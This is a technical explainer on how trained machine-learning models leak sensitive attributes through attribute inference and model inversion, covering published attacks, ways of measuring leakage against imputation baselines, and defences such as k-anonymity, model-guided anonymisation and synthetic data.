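# Defending Trained Models Against Attribute Inference and Model Inversion

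## How a trained model gives away a sensitive attribute

Attribute inference is the use of a machine-learning model, together with some known facts about a person, to work out a sensitive fact about that person. The model is usually an ordinary predictor that a hospital, bank or polling firm has fitted to personal records. It takes in fields such as age, weight and diagnosis and returns a dose, a credit decision or a category. The sensitive fact (the *sensitive attribute*) is typically one of the input fields, and nobody designed the model to reveal it. But someone who has the output and most of the inputs can often narrow down the missing one, because training has fixed a relation between the inputs and the output. A defender has to weaken or hide that relation without ruining the predictions.

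Research on this subject began with a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height explain about 54% of the variation in dose, so researchers have built many dosing formulas that take the genes as inputs. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether such a formula exposes the genes of the patients whose data was used to fit it. They fitted a linear regression to 2,644 patients from an international dataset and held back another 853. Their attacker could query the model and knew the patient's stable dose, summary statistics of the kind that studies publish, and either basic demographics (age, race, height, weight)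 or every field except the genes.

VKORC1 comes in three combinations, and always guessing the most common one is right for 36% of patients. The attack on the dosing model was right for up to 58%. A regression built specifically to predict the gene from the same data did only about 5 points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built regression improved on that.

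The attack on VKORC1 was also about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for those held back. This small gap persisted when the researchers re-split the data 100 times. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from a relation between gene and dose that holds for warfarin patients in general, and only a little came from training the model on these patients' records. Different defences work against these two sources of leakage.

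### Attribute inference, model inversion and membership inference

Fredrikson and colleagues called their attack "model inversion". A year later, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart also used the name for rebuilding a recognisable picture of someone's face from a face-recognition model, given only the person's name. The original attack fills in one field of one real record, so its result is either right or wrong. Face reconstruction produces a typical example of a class. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* that it can succeed without coming close to any particular training photograph.

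Papers have used these names inconsistently ever since. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, list papers that use "model inversion" as a synonym for attribute inference, papers that treat attribute inference as one type of model inversion, and one that also includes membership inference as a type. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, still classes attribute inference as "partial inversion", whereas *Robust Privacy* (2026) avoids the inversion label because the attack recovers only some of a person's attributes. Outside quotations, "attribute inference" below means filling in the missing field, and "model inversion" means reconstructing whole inputs such as faces.

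Membership inference is instead used to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Learning this can be damaging in itself, for instance when everyone in the training data has the same illness. One of the attribute inference attacks also uses membership inference as a component.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, limits the term *attribute inference attacks* to attacks on "a training data record". But the warfarin attack worked nearly as well on patients outside the training data, so a defender who checks only the training records would miss the risk to those other patients.

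### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can access. With *black-box* access, they can only send inputs and read the outputs. With *white-box* access, they also have the model's parameters and, in a neural network, its inner activations. Some black-box services return only a predicted label, while others also return a confidence score for each possible label.

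Small differences in access can matter a lot. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart studied decision trees on BigML, a platform where owners could publish models for others to query or download. The downloadable description of a tree included the number of training records that had followed each path through it. Using those counts, their attack inferred answers to intimate survey questions from two trees with no false positives for people the attacker knew were in the training data. It was much less precise for people outside the training data. The warfarin attack used only queries.

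### Trying each value

The warfarin attack rests on a simple procedure. The attacker takes the target's known fields, fills in the first possible value of the sensitive attribute, and queries the model. Then the attacker does the same with every other possible value. Each value gets a score, and the highest score wins. For a model that sorts people into classes, Mehnaz and colleagues write the score as

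$$\text{score}(t) = \Pr[t]\cdot C[y, y'_t]$$

Here $t$ is the candidate value, and $\Pr[t]$ is its prior, or how common it is in the population. The attacker knows the true outcome $y$, and $y'_t$ is the model's output when the attacker fills in $t$. The weight $C[y, y'_t]$ is the probability that the model outputs $y'_t$ when the truth is $y$. (The 2014 paper reverses the conditional and uses the probability of the true dose given the model's output. This makes little difference for a linear regression, where the weight is a bell curve over the size of the error.) If the attacker lacks other fields too, the attack tries every way of completing the record and adds up the scores.

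In an invented example, a gene has two variants, A with prior probability 0.3 and B with prior probability 0.7. The attacker knows that the patient's dose is high. The model outputs "high" when the attacker fills in A and "low" when the attacker fills in B. When the true dose is high, the model outputs "high" 80% of the time and "low" the other 20%.

| Variant | Prior | Model's output | Weight when the true dose is high | Score |
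|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | high | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.7 | low | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The attack returns A, although B is more than twice as common. If the model did not use the gene and output "high" for both variants, both weights would be 0.8, and the scores would be 0.24 for A and 0.56 for B. The attack would then return B, which the attacker would have guessed without the model.

The quantity that changed between the two versions is the *influence* of the sensitive attribute: how much the model's output moves when only that attribute changes. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out its effect for a regression with a two-valued attribute whose values are equally common. If switching the value moves the output by $\tau$, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the attacker guesses correctly with probability

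$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below $x$. With no influence this is 50%, a coin toss. When the attribute moves the output by twice the typical error it is about 84%, and at four times the typical error about 98%.

The formula also separates the two parts of the leak in the warfarin data. An overfitted model makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones, so $\sigma$ is smaller for people in the training data and the attack works better on them than on outsiders. Yeom and colleagues call this difference in success rate the *attribute advantage*. If the errors on outsiders are twice as large, then in the 84% case the attacker is right about 69% of the time for outsiders, and the advantage is 15 points. But as influence grows further, the attacker succeeds almost every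 time on both groups and the advantage shrinks towards zero. A low attribute advantage can therefore mean that the model exposes nobody or that it exposes everybody equally.

The same arithmetic makes the attack weak at finding rare values. Lowering A's prior in the example to 0.05 reduces its score to 0.04, against 0.19 for B, so the attack never names A. Mehnaz and colleagues found this weakness using a US social survey in which about 20% of people said they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Against a neural network trained on 15,235 of the respondents, the attack flagged six people as having said yes and was right about one. This is a serious limitation because a secret is often the rarer value. It also means that a defence can look good only because the attack used to test it would have failed anyway.

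### Three other routes to the same attribute

**Using a membership test.** Yeom and colleagues exploit the fact that the person's real record was in the training data, while a copy with the wrong value in the sensitive field almost certainly was not. Their attacker creates a copy of the record for each possible value and runs a membership test on each copy. The test can be as simple as checking whether the model's error is unusually small. The attacker then picks the most common value among those that pass. On the warfarin data, this did better than the direct attack, which surprised the researchers. The attack depends on the model behaving differently on training records than on other records, so it should become less effective as overfitting decreases.

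**Comparing confidence scores, or only labels.** Mehnaz and colleagues wanted an attack that did not lean on priors. In their confidence-score attack, CSMIA, the attacker again tries every value, knowing the target's true label, and one of three cases applies:

- If only one value leads the model to the correct label, the attacker picks that value.
- If several do, the attacker picks the one with the highest confidence.
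- If none does, the attacker picks the one with the lowest confidence, on the reasoning that the model should be least sure of a mistake when the rest of the record is true.

Their label-only attack, LOMIA, uses only the first case. The attacker keeps the records for which exactly one value of the sensitive attribute gives the correct label, and assumes that value is the true one. In a test against a decision tree trained on census records, with marital status as the sensitive attribute, 9,263 of the 35,222 training records qualified, and the value was right for 7,254 of them (78%). The attacker then trains a second model on the qualifying records to predict the sensitive attribute from the other fields and the true label, and applies it to all the records. LOMIA performed about as well as CSMIA.

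**Using neuron activations.** *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) presents a white-box attack on neural networks. The attacker needs *auxiliary data*, which are records they already hold that include the sensitive attribute. To find Hispanic patients, for example, the attacker sets the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" in every auxiliary record, runs the records through the network, and looks for neurons that are more active for the patients who really are Hispanic. Since the field is now the same in every record, these neurons must be responding to how the rest of the record fits with it. The attacker takes the ten neurons that correlate best with the attribute, averages their activations weighted by those correlations, and flags any target record that scores above a threshold. In a network trained on Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures,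 the best neuron had a correlation of 0.39 with Hispanic ethnicity and the top ten averaged above 0.27. Each neuron was a weak indicator by itself, but the ten combined gave a usable signal.

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the target's other fields, or most of them. Apart from the neuron attack, they also use the true outcome. Their further requirements differ:

| Attack | Needed from the model | Needed besides |
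|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues | Predicted value or label | How common each value is; how often and how far the model errs |
| Yeom and colleagues | Enough output for a membership test | How common each value is |
| CSMIA | Label and confidence score | Nothing more |
| LOMIA | Label only | Other fields and true labels for a whole set of records |
| Neuron attack | Inner activations | Auxiliary records that include the sensitive attribute |

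An attacker who succeeds with any of these attacks might have done as well by *imputation*, which means guessing the value from the known fields without the model, so success alone does not show that the model leaked the value.

### Why usefulness and leakage go together

In the gene example, the attack succeeds because the model is accurate. If the model recognised high doses only 70% of the time, the scores for A and B would tie at 0.21, and below 70% the attacker would go back to guessing B. The attack also requires the model to use the gene, and using the gene is the purpose of a genetic dosing model. Removing the gene's influence would stop the leak but also remove the benefit to the patient.

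Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz tested this more directly in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025). They drew 19 training sets from a large dataset of census records and 19 from a large dataset of hospital records, varying how strongly the sensitive attribute correlated with the outcome. On the census data, the success of CSMIA and LOMIA rose steadily as the magnitude of the correlation increased from 0.2 to 0.9. On the hospital data, it rose similarly from 0.3 upwards. Within a single dataset, strengthening the correlation among women and weakening it among men made the attacks more successful on women and less successful on men.

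An accurate model does not necessarily leak a sensitive attribute. Mehnaz and colleagues accept that models with more predictive power are more exposed to face reconstruction, but their evidence suggests that high predictive power is not the root cause of attribute inference. The two findings seem compatible, because the risk of attribute inference depends on how much the model relies on the sensitive attribute, and a model can be very accurate while hardly using it. Such a model is easy to defend. The hard cases are those like warfarin, where the sensitive attribute is among the best predictors available.

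A defender can intervene at four points. Before training, the defender can blur the records, drop the sensitive field, or remove records so that the field no longer correlates with the outcome. During training, penalties on overfitting or the calibrated noise of differential privacy limit how closely the model fits individual records, which mainly addresses the smaller, 3-point part of the warfarin leak. The designer can also restrict the model's structure, for example by controlling where in a decision tree the sensitive attribute may appear. Finally, the owner can limit who may query the model and what it returns. Keeping the activations private prevents the neuron attack. Withholding confidence scores prevents CSMIA but not LOMIA.

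## Measuring the leak before choosing a defence

A defender who runs one of these attacks may find that it is right for 80% of patients, but that figure means little without a baseline. Researchers have used three measures. *Raw accuracy* is the share of people whose sensitive attribute the attack gets right. The *attribute advantage* of Yeom and colleagues compares the attack's accuracy on training records with its accuracy on records outside the training set. The *gain over imputation* compares the attack with what the same attacker could achieve without the model.

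Suppose that half of a hospital's patients carry a gene variant. An attack on the hospital's model is right for 80% of the patients in the training data and for 78% of comparable patients outside it. Without the model, an attacker who holds 5,000 similar records could impute the variant correctly for 79% of the training patients, and an attacker who holds 50 records could do so for 60%. (The numbers are invented.)

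| Yardstick | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 80 | 80% |
| Attribute advantage | 80 − 78 | 2 points |
| Gain over imputation, attacker with 5,000 records | 80 − 79 | 1 point |
| Gain over imputation, attacker with 50 records | 80 − 60 | 20 points |

The model looks dangerous by the first measure and nearly harmless by the second. The gain over imputation depends on what the attacker already has. The choice of measure also affects the choice of defence, because a defence that completely removed the 2-point advantage could leave most of the 20-point gain.

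### How much the model adds to imputation

Earlier papers had mostly compared their attacks with random guessing or with always choosing the most common value. To test whether the attacks also beat imputation, Jayaraman and Evans built two large datasets. Texas-100X contains 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 contains about 1.7 million US census records from 2019, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset. The hospital network overfitted (61% accuracy on its training records, 46% on others), while the census network hardly did (88% and 86%).

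They first measured how often each method named the right value:

| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospital: gender | Hospital: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model confidence × imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

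In three of the four columns, both older attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. CSMIA's 6% on race is plausible because race has seven values here and CSMIA ignores how common each one is. CSMIA did beat imputation on gender in the census data. The last row is Jayaraman and Evans's own black-box attack, which multiplies the model's confidence in the true outcome by the imputed probability of each value. It beat imputation by 1 to 5 points, and they attribute its success mainly to imputation.

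An attacker may want only a short list of people who very probably have the sensitive value, and not care about average accuracy. So the researchers also ranked 10,000 training records with each attack and measured the share of the top 100 that had the value. This is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), also called precision. The targets were Hispanic patients, about 28% of the hospital records, and Asian respondents, about 6% of the census records, so random picks would have PPVs of about 28% and 6%. The attacker held 5,000, 500 or 50 auxiliary records, none from the training data.

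| PPV of the top 100 | Hospital: 5,000 | 500 | 50 | Census: 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| With black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| With neuron activations | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no difference beyond the variation between runs. With 50 hospital records, imputation did slightly worse than random picks, while the attack that also used the network's neurons was right half the time. Black-box access helped much less. Census imputation did worse with 500 records than with 50, which is hard to explain and is a reason not to rest a conclusion on one small-sample baseline.

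Imputation also did worse when the attacker's records were unrepresentative. It fell from 62% to 44% when all 5,000 records came from the hospitals with the fewest patients, where Hispanic patients are rarer. The neuron attack without imputation stayed at 49%.

The model also exposes some people even to a well-informed attacker, which the averages don't show. When the attacker had 5,000 hospital records, imputation gave about 76 of the 10,000 patients a low probability of being Hispanic, but the neuron attack scored them very high. About 39 of the 76 were Hispanic.

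### Leaking the dataset or the distribution

Jayaraman and Evans distinguish between leaks of the *dataset*, which reveal something about particular training records, and leaks of the *distribution*, which reveal patterns in the population the records came from. An attacker can apply those patterns to anyone. They concluded that their neuron attack exploits a leak of the distribution.

Part of their evidence comes from a copy of the hospital network trained with differential privacy. The neuron attack on that copy had a PPV of 49% on training patients and 48% on outsiders, an attribute advantage of 1 point. Its gain over imputation was 22 points for an attacker with 50 records. But differential privacy is designed to shrink the gap between training patients and outsiders, so this is weak evidence about an ordinary network. The more convincing evidence is that most of the exposed patients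 stayed exposed after the researchers deleted their records and retrained the network without differential privacy.

The kind of leak matters to patients as well as to the defender. A patient who worries about a dataset leak can refuse to contribute a record. Refusing doesn't protect them from a distribution leak, because the model learns the same pattern from other people's records. Only the model's owner can reduce that risk, by limiting who has access to the model or what it discloses.

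### Is a population pattern a privacy breach?

Some of the best-known privacy researchers would not count a distribution leak as a leak. Jayaraman and Evans cite a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the view that statistical inference is just science. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), written by ten specialists during a dispute over US census data, makes the argument at more length. It gives the example of an imaginary 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer, but scientists established the link before he was born, so their studies cannot have violated his privacy. The census dispute concerned a method that predicts a person's ethnicity from their surname and address. The prediction can change when the person moves house,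 and the researchers take this to show that the method describes a relation between names, places and ethnicity, not the individual.

Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, turn this view into a way of measuring leakage. They start from the principle that releasing a dataset does not violate the privacy of someone who is absent from it and independent of everyone in it. Any inference about such outsiders is therefore allowed, and an attack reveals a vulnerability only if it predicts the secrets of people in the dataset more accurately than outsiders' secrets can be predicted. To compute this baseline, the defender removes some people from the data, fits the best available predictor to everyone else, and measures how accurately it predicts the removed people's secrets.

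The resulting baseline can be very high. Francis and Wagner measured it on 10,127 bank customers with ordinary, untuned models. For four of the six categorical fields, the models made no mistakes when they skipped lower-confidence predictions. An attack can therefore be right every time and still reveal nothing beyond the general pattern. On these grounds, Francis and Wagner call the warfarin attack's 3-point edge on training patients negligible and conclude that the attack "should not be regarded as a vulnerability".

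Their baseline differs from imputation because the defender computes it from the private records. It therefore assumes the attacker already knows patterns that may not be available anywhere else. Comparing an attack with this baseline can never reveal a distribution leak, however useful that leak would be to an attacker who has only the model.

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, had already argued that such leaks should count as disclosure. He used an older definition from the statistician Dalenius, under which a release discloses something if it lets people determine a value more accurately than they could without it. Cormode built a simple classifier from noisy counts of census and survey answers to predict people's occupation, marital status or income. In his test on occupation, it was about as accurate for people whose answers he had withheld as for those in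 the data. For predictions made with more than 80% confidence, accuracy reached 85% in some cases. In the marital status test, about a quarter of people had predictions above that confidence level.

In Cormode's view, an attacker who is now confident of someone's secret does not care whether that person took part in the study. No attacker would pay for a genetic study that takes years and costs millions of dollars just to learn about one person, he argues, but anyone can build a classifier from its published statistics for free. Jayaraman and Evans similarly argue that an attack that beats imputation is a legitimate cause for alarm unless the distribution is already public, in which case releasing the model adds no risk.

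The disagreement is largely about what "privacy" should cover. Francis and Wagner accept that a dataset linking smoking to health costs can raise the premiums of a smoker who is not in it, but do not call this a violation of that smoker's privacy. Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014), in *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, distinguish "population privacy" from "individual privacy" and set population privacy aside, because people cannot easily protect themselves from that kind of disclosure. Jayaraman and Evans conclude from the same fact that the protection has to come from the model's side. A presentation published by the Future of Privacy Forum (2016) proposes a compromise, which is to test whether including a person's record changes the prediction about them and let ethics committees judge what kinds of prediction are acceptable.

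A defender does not have to settle this argument, but does need to know which quantity a given result refers to. The two camps might agree about warfarin, since other published dosing formulas already contain the relation between gene and dose, and an attacker may learn little from one more model. A model fitted to a hospital's unpublished records on a rare disease is a harder case, because the attribute advantage could be close to zero even though the model is the attacker's only source for the pattern.

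### Realistic imputation and exposed groups

The finding that black-box attacks add little assumes that the attacker has good data for imputation. Kabir and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have such data. Two of them helped design CSMIA and LOMIA, so they had a stake in the answer, but their experiments address a real gap. They distinguish *ideal* imputation, which uses auxiliary data that matches the training data even within small groups, from *practical* imputation, where the match is imperfect.

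In the training data from Adult, a widely used set of census records, 52% of people had the positive value of the sensitive attribute. When that share was only 10% or 20% in the attacker's own data, imputation did worse than the attacks CSMIA (70.0% accuracy) and LOMIA (70.6%), whether the attacker held 100 records or 5,000. This test is harsh on imputation, since an attacker who knew the true share from public statistics could reweight the data. A subtler mismatch also made imputation less accurate. The attacker's data had the right overall correlation between the sensitive attribute and income, but the correlation was the same in every occupation, when in reality it ranged from 0.17 to 0.55. Both attacks then beat imputation in three of the five occupations where the correlation was above average. Both did worse than ideal imputation, which was right 74.5% of the time on Adult as a whole.

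Kabir and colleagues' other objection is that an overall score averages exposed groups with safe ones. They devised a way for an attacker to find the exposed groups without any auxiliary data. Take marital status as the secret and income as the outcome:

1. The attacker picks a group, such as one occupation, and queries the model about each member twice, once as "married" and once as "single".
2. The attacker keeps the people for whom the model gets the income right both times, and plots the two confidence scores against each other.
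3. The attacker fits one line through the high earners and another through the low earners. If marriage and income are closely linked in this group, the model is more confident about high earners when they are "married" and about low earners when they are "single", so the lines point in different directions.
4. The attacker ranks the groups by the angle between the lines and attacks those with the widest angles.

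On census records from 51 states and districts, this ranking agreed closely with the true ranking by CSMIA's success (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). On hospital records the correlation was also strong but negative (−0.93), so an attacker would have to know whether to reverse the ranking.

On Adult, choosing the most exposed tenth of the records by occupation raised the accuracy of both attacks from about 70% to about 82%. Combining occupation with type of work, race and sex raised it to about 87%. Ideal imputation, targeted in a similar way, reached 78%, and practical imputation 69%. These are the most informative targeting results because the researchers had not adjusted Adult's correlations, as they had in the other two datasets. They also report 100% accuracy for the most exposed 1% of the hospital records, but that figure deserves more caution because accuracy for the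 most exposed 5% was only 66% to 68%.

The comparison with imputation has a weakness, because each method chose its own targets. An attack may have picked a group in which nearly everyone is married, so guessing "married" for everyone would do well without any model. Francis and Wagner avoid this problem by computing the baseline on exactly the people for whom the attack made a prediction, and a defender can do the same.

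### Choosing a metric when the secret is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure of the leak when few people have the sensitive value. Of the 15,235 people in the social survey's training data, 3,017 answered yes to the question about X-rated films, so always guessing "no" is right 80.2% of the time but identifies none of the people who answered yes. Mehnaz and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures, which use all four results: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

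The *G-mean* combines the share of real positives that the attack finds with the share of real negatives that it leaves alone:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\cdot\frac{TN}{TN+FP}}$$

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how well the guesses correlate with the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

An attack that always gives the same answer scores 0 on both the MCC and the G-mean. Random guessing scores 0 on the MCC and at most 50% on the G-mean. The third row of the table below shows Fredrikson and colleagues' attack on the survey's neural network. That attack flagged only six people. The last row shows a hypothetical attack that flags 1,000 people and is right about 700 of them.

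| Attack | Accuracy | PPV | G-mean | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 80.2% | none flagged | 0% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 19.8% | 50% | 0 |
| Fredrikson and colleagues | 80.2% | 17% | 2% | 0.00 |
| Invented attack | 82.8% | 70% | 48% | 0.33 |

The invented attack exposes 700 people, yet its accuracy is less than 3 points above that of always answering "no". A defender could detect this leak from either the MCC or the PPV. The attack's G-mean is slightly below that of a coin toss because the attack missed 2,317 people. An attacker who wants a reliable list would not mind missing them, so a defender should not rely on the G-mean alone.

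PPV has the opposite blind spot, since an attack that flags one person and happens to be right scores 100%. For this reason Francis and Wagner report precision together with *coverage*, for which they often use the share of people about whom the attack makes a prediction at all. They also rescale precision to show how much of the possible improvement an attack achieved:

$$\frac{P_{\text{attack}}-P_{\text{baseline}}}{1-P_{\text{baseline}}}$$

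Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% and raising it from 94% to 97% both score 0.5, because each halves the errors. The rescaled score doesn't show how reliable the predictions are, so it should be reported with precision and coverage.

### A measuring procedure

The following steps combine these methods.

1. **Describe the attacker.** Write down which value of which field is the secret, which other fields the attacker knows, what access the attacker has to the model, and what similar records the attacker could plausibly get. Before training, set aside a random group of people to serve as outsiders.
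2. **Run several attacks on both groups.** Include the neuron attack if anyone outside will see the network's activations. Use the same score threshold for training people and outsiders. The difference in success is the attribute advantage.
3. **Run imputation on the same people.** Give it the same known fields as the attack, including the true outcome if the attack uses it. Repeat with perhaps 50, 500 and 5,000 auxiliary records, and again with records from a different place or population. The difference between attack and imputation is the model's contribution for each kind of attacker.
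4. **Report PPV with coverage.** Rank people by attack score and give the PPV for the top 100 and for some longer lists, next to the share of people who have the value anyway. Add the MCC for the whole group. Repeat the training and the attacks several times and report the spread.
5. **Look below the average.** Repeat the comparison within occupations, regions, sexes and combinations of these. Then list the people whom the attack flags correctly and imputation misses.
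6. **Match the defence to the result.** A large attribute advantage calls for defences that limit what the model learns from individual records. If the advantage is small but the gain over imputation is large, those defences will probably not help much, and the defender has to weaken the model's use of the sensitive attribute or restrict access to the model.

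## Anonymising the training data

Defenders can make the records less revealing before training. The oldest way to do this is *k-anonymity*, which Latanya Sweeney proposed in 2002 for organisations that wanted to publish tables of personal data. Even after the names are removed from such a table, an outsider may recognise someone from a combination of fields such as age, sex and postcode, known as *quasi-identifiers*. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others. The table's owner achieves this by making values coarser and, where that fails, by deleting records.

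In this invented table of five patients, coarser values produce a group of three and a group of two, so k is 2:

| Patient | True age | True postcode | Published age | Published postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4021 | 30–39 | 402* | Asthma |
| 2 | 34 | 4027 | 30–39 | 402* | Diabetes |
| 3 | 38 | 4029 | 30–39 | 402* | Asthma |
| 4 | 52 | 4113 | 50–59 | 411* | HIV |
| 5 | 57 | 4118 | 50–59 | 411* | HIV |

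Suppose someone sees the published columns and knows that a 57-year-old colleague from postcode 4118 is among the patients. They can't tell which of the last two records is the colleague's, and in general their chance of picking the right record is at most 1/k. They still learn the colleague's diagnosis, because both records list HIV. A group of a thousand people with the same diagnosis would reveal it in the same way.

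Two later definitions address this. Under *l-diversity*, every group must contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. The first group above passes for l = 2 and the second fails, so the owner would have to merge the groups or delete the second. The simplest form of l-diversity is still weak, because a group in which 99 of 100 people have HIV also passes for l = 2. Stricter forms require the values to be reasonably balanced, but a balanced group can also reveal information. If 1% of all patients have HIV, learning that someone belongs to a group where half do raises their probability of having it from 1% to 50%.

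*t-closeness* deals with this by comparing each group with the whole table. The distribution of the sensitive attribute in a group, $P_{\text{group}}$, may differ from its distribution in the table by at most a chosen distance $t$:

$$D(P_{\text{group}}, P_{\text{table}}) \le t$$

At $t = 0$ the quasi-identifiers contain no information about the diagnosis, so imputing it from them no longer works. This also removes the relation between diagnosis and the other fields from the data, and that relation may be part of what the model is supposed to learn.

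### Letting the model guide the anonymisation

Models trained on k-anonymised data have tended to be inaccurate, because general-purpose methods coarsen the data without regard to what the model needs. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, proposed a method that takes this into account:

1. Train a model on the raw records and note its prediction for each one.
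2. Fit a decision tree that imitates those predictions, with at least k training records in every leaf (an end point of the tree).
3. In each leaf, find the most common label, and among the records with that label choose the one closest to the leaf's median. Overwrite the quasi-identifiers of every record in the leaf with the values from that record.
4. Retrain the model on the altered records.

After anonymisation, each record matches at least k − 1 others on its quasi-identifiers. If the model makes similar predictions for a 31-year-old and a 34-year-old, the decision tree can group them with little loss of accuracy. The method does not change the training algorithm, so it also works when an outside company does the training. New records can be given to the model unchanged because the anonymised data uses the same fields and units as the original.

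The same property probably limits the method as a defence against attribute inference. The tree will tend to split on a sensitive field that strongly affects the predictions, so the altered records will keep the field's true value. The method should blur the field, by merging records with different values, mainly when it has little effect on the predictions, and so leave much of its influence intact in cases like warfarin.

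Goldsteen and colleagues tested their method on Adult, the census dataset from the previous section, and on about 421,000 records from a lending company. It produced more accurate models than three standard k-anonymity algorithms in every comparison, with k as high as 1,000 and up to 18 quasi-identifiers. An older technique that builds the tree from the true labels did about as well for decision trees and random forests, and slightly worse for neural networks.

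Most of the study's privacy evidence concerns membership inference. The attacker had part of the training data and was tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and model | k | Attack accuracy, before and after | Model accuracy on new records, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, random forest | 50 | 58%, 51% | 83%, 83% |
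| Census, neural network | 25 | 53%, 50% | 89%, 82% |
| Loans, random forest | 100 | 67%, 51% | 92%, 92% |
| Loans, neural network | 200 | 54%, 50% | 95%, 92% |

The random forests provide the persuasive evidence for anonymisation, because the attack on the neural networks was barely better than guessing even before anonymisation. One of those networks also lost 7 points of accuracy. Differential privacy gave similar protection, but reduced accuracy on the loan data by 5 to 11 points more than anonymisation did.

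### The one attribute inference test

Goldsteen and colleagues tested attribute inference on a single model, a decision tree, and a single dataset, Nursery, which describes applications to nursery schools. The only secret feature they tested was "social", which rates the family's social situation. They set k to 100 and treated every field as a quasi-identifier, including the secret one.

| | Original tree | After anonymisation |
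|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Precision for "problematic" | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Recall for "problematic" | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Tree's accuracy on new records | 0.68 | 0.74 |

(Precision is the PPV. Recall is the share of the "problematic" families that the attack found.)

If the three attack figures all refer to whether a family is "problematic", they imply that about a third of the families are. Always answering "no" would then have been right about 66% of the time, which is more often than the attack was right even against the unprotected tree. Precision is more informative than accuracy here. The attack's 41% precision against the unprotected tree was somewhat better than picking families at random, and its 31% after anonymisation was no better. So anonymisation seems to have removed the signal the attack used, but that signal was weak.

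It's hard to conclude much beyond that. The tree became more accurate after anonymisation, which suggests that the original had overfitted. An ordinary tree with at least 100 records per leaf might have resisted the attack equally well, but Goldsteen and colleagues did not test one. They also did not include an imputation baseline or run the attack on people outside the training data, which Francis and Wagner would require before calling the original result a leak. Nursery is also an odd choice of dataset, because it contains every possible combination of its input fields exactly once, so the other inputs alone carry no information about "social". In hospital or census data they usually do, and the test doesn't show whether the method helps there.

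The method also needs records that resemble each other. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping histories with many fields, accuracy fell from 66% to 24% at k = 2, the weakest possible setting. With so many fields, even a person's nearest match differs from them in many ways, so merging the two records destroys much of the information. Differential privacy also did badly on this dataset, but kept accuracy at 42%.

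### Synthetic records

A defender can also train on synthetic records. A generator learns the statistical patterns in the real table and produces new rows that follow them. The more recent tests of this approach, and of k-anonymity, attack the released table rather than a model trained on it. These tests are still informative because anyone who has the table can train the model themselves, so the model can reveal no more about the real records than the table does, and may reveal less.

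The broadest comparison is by Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, whose attacks won a 2025 competition run by NIST. They ran fourteen attacks against thirteen ways of producing a safer table. In one experiment they used 1,000 census records, and the attacker knew everything about a person except whether their income was high. The score gives more weight to rarer values, so that always guessing the commoner answer earns 50 and a perfect attack earns 100. These are averages over three attacks:

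| Method | People in the data | Outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity by deleting rare records | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Swapping values between records | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM (synthetic) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (synthetic) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN (synthetic) | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST (synthetic, differentially private, ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

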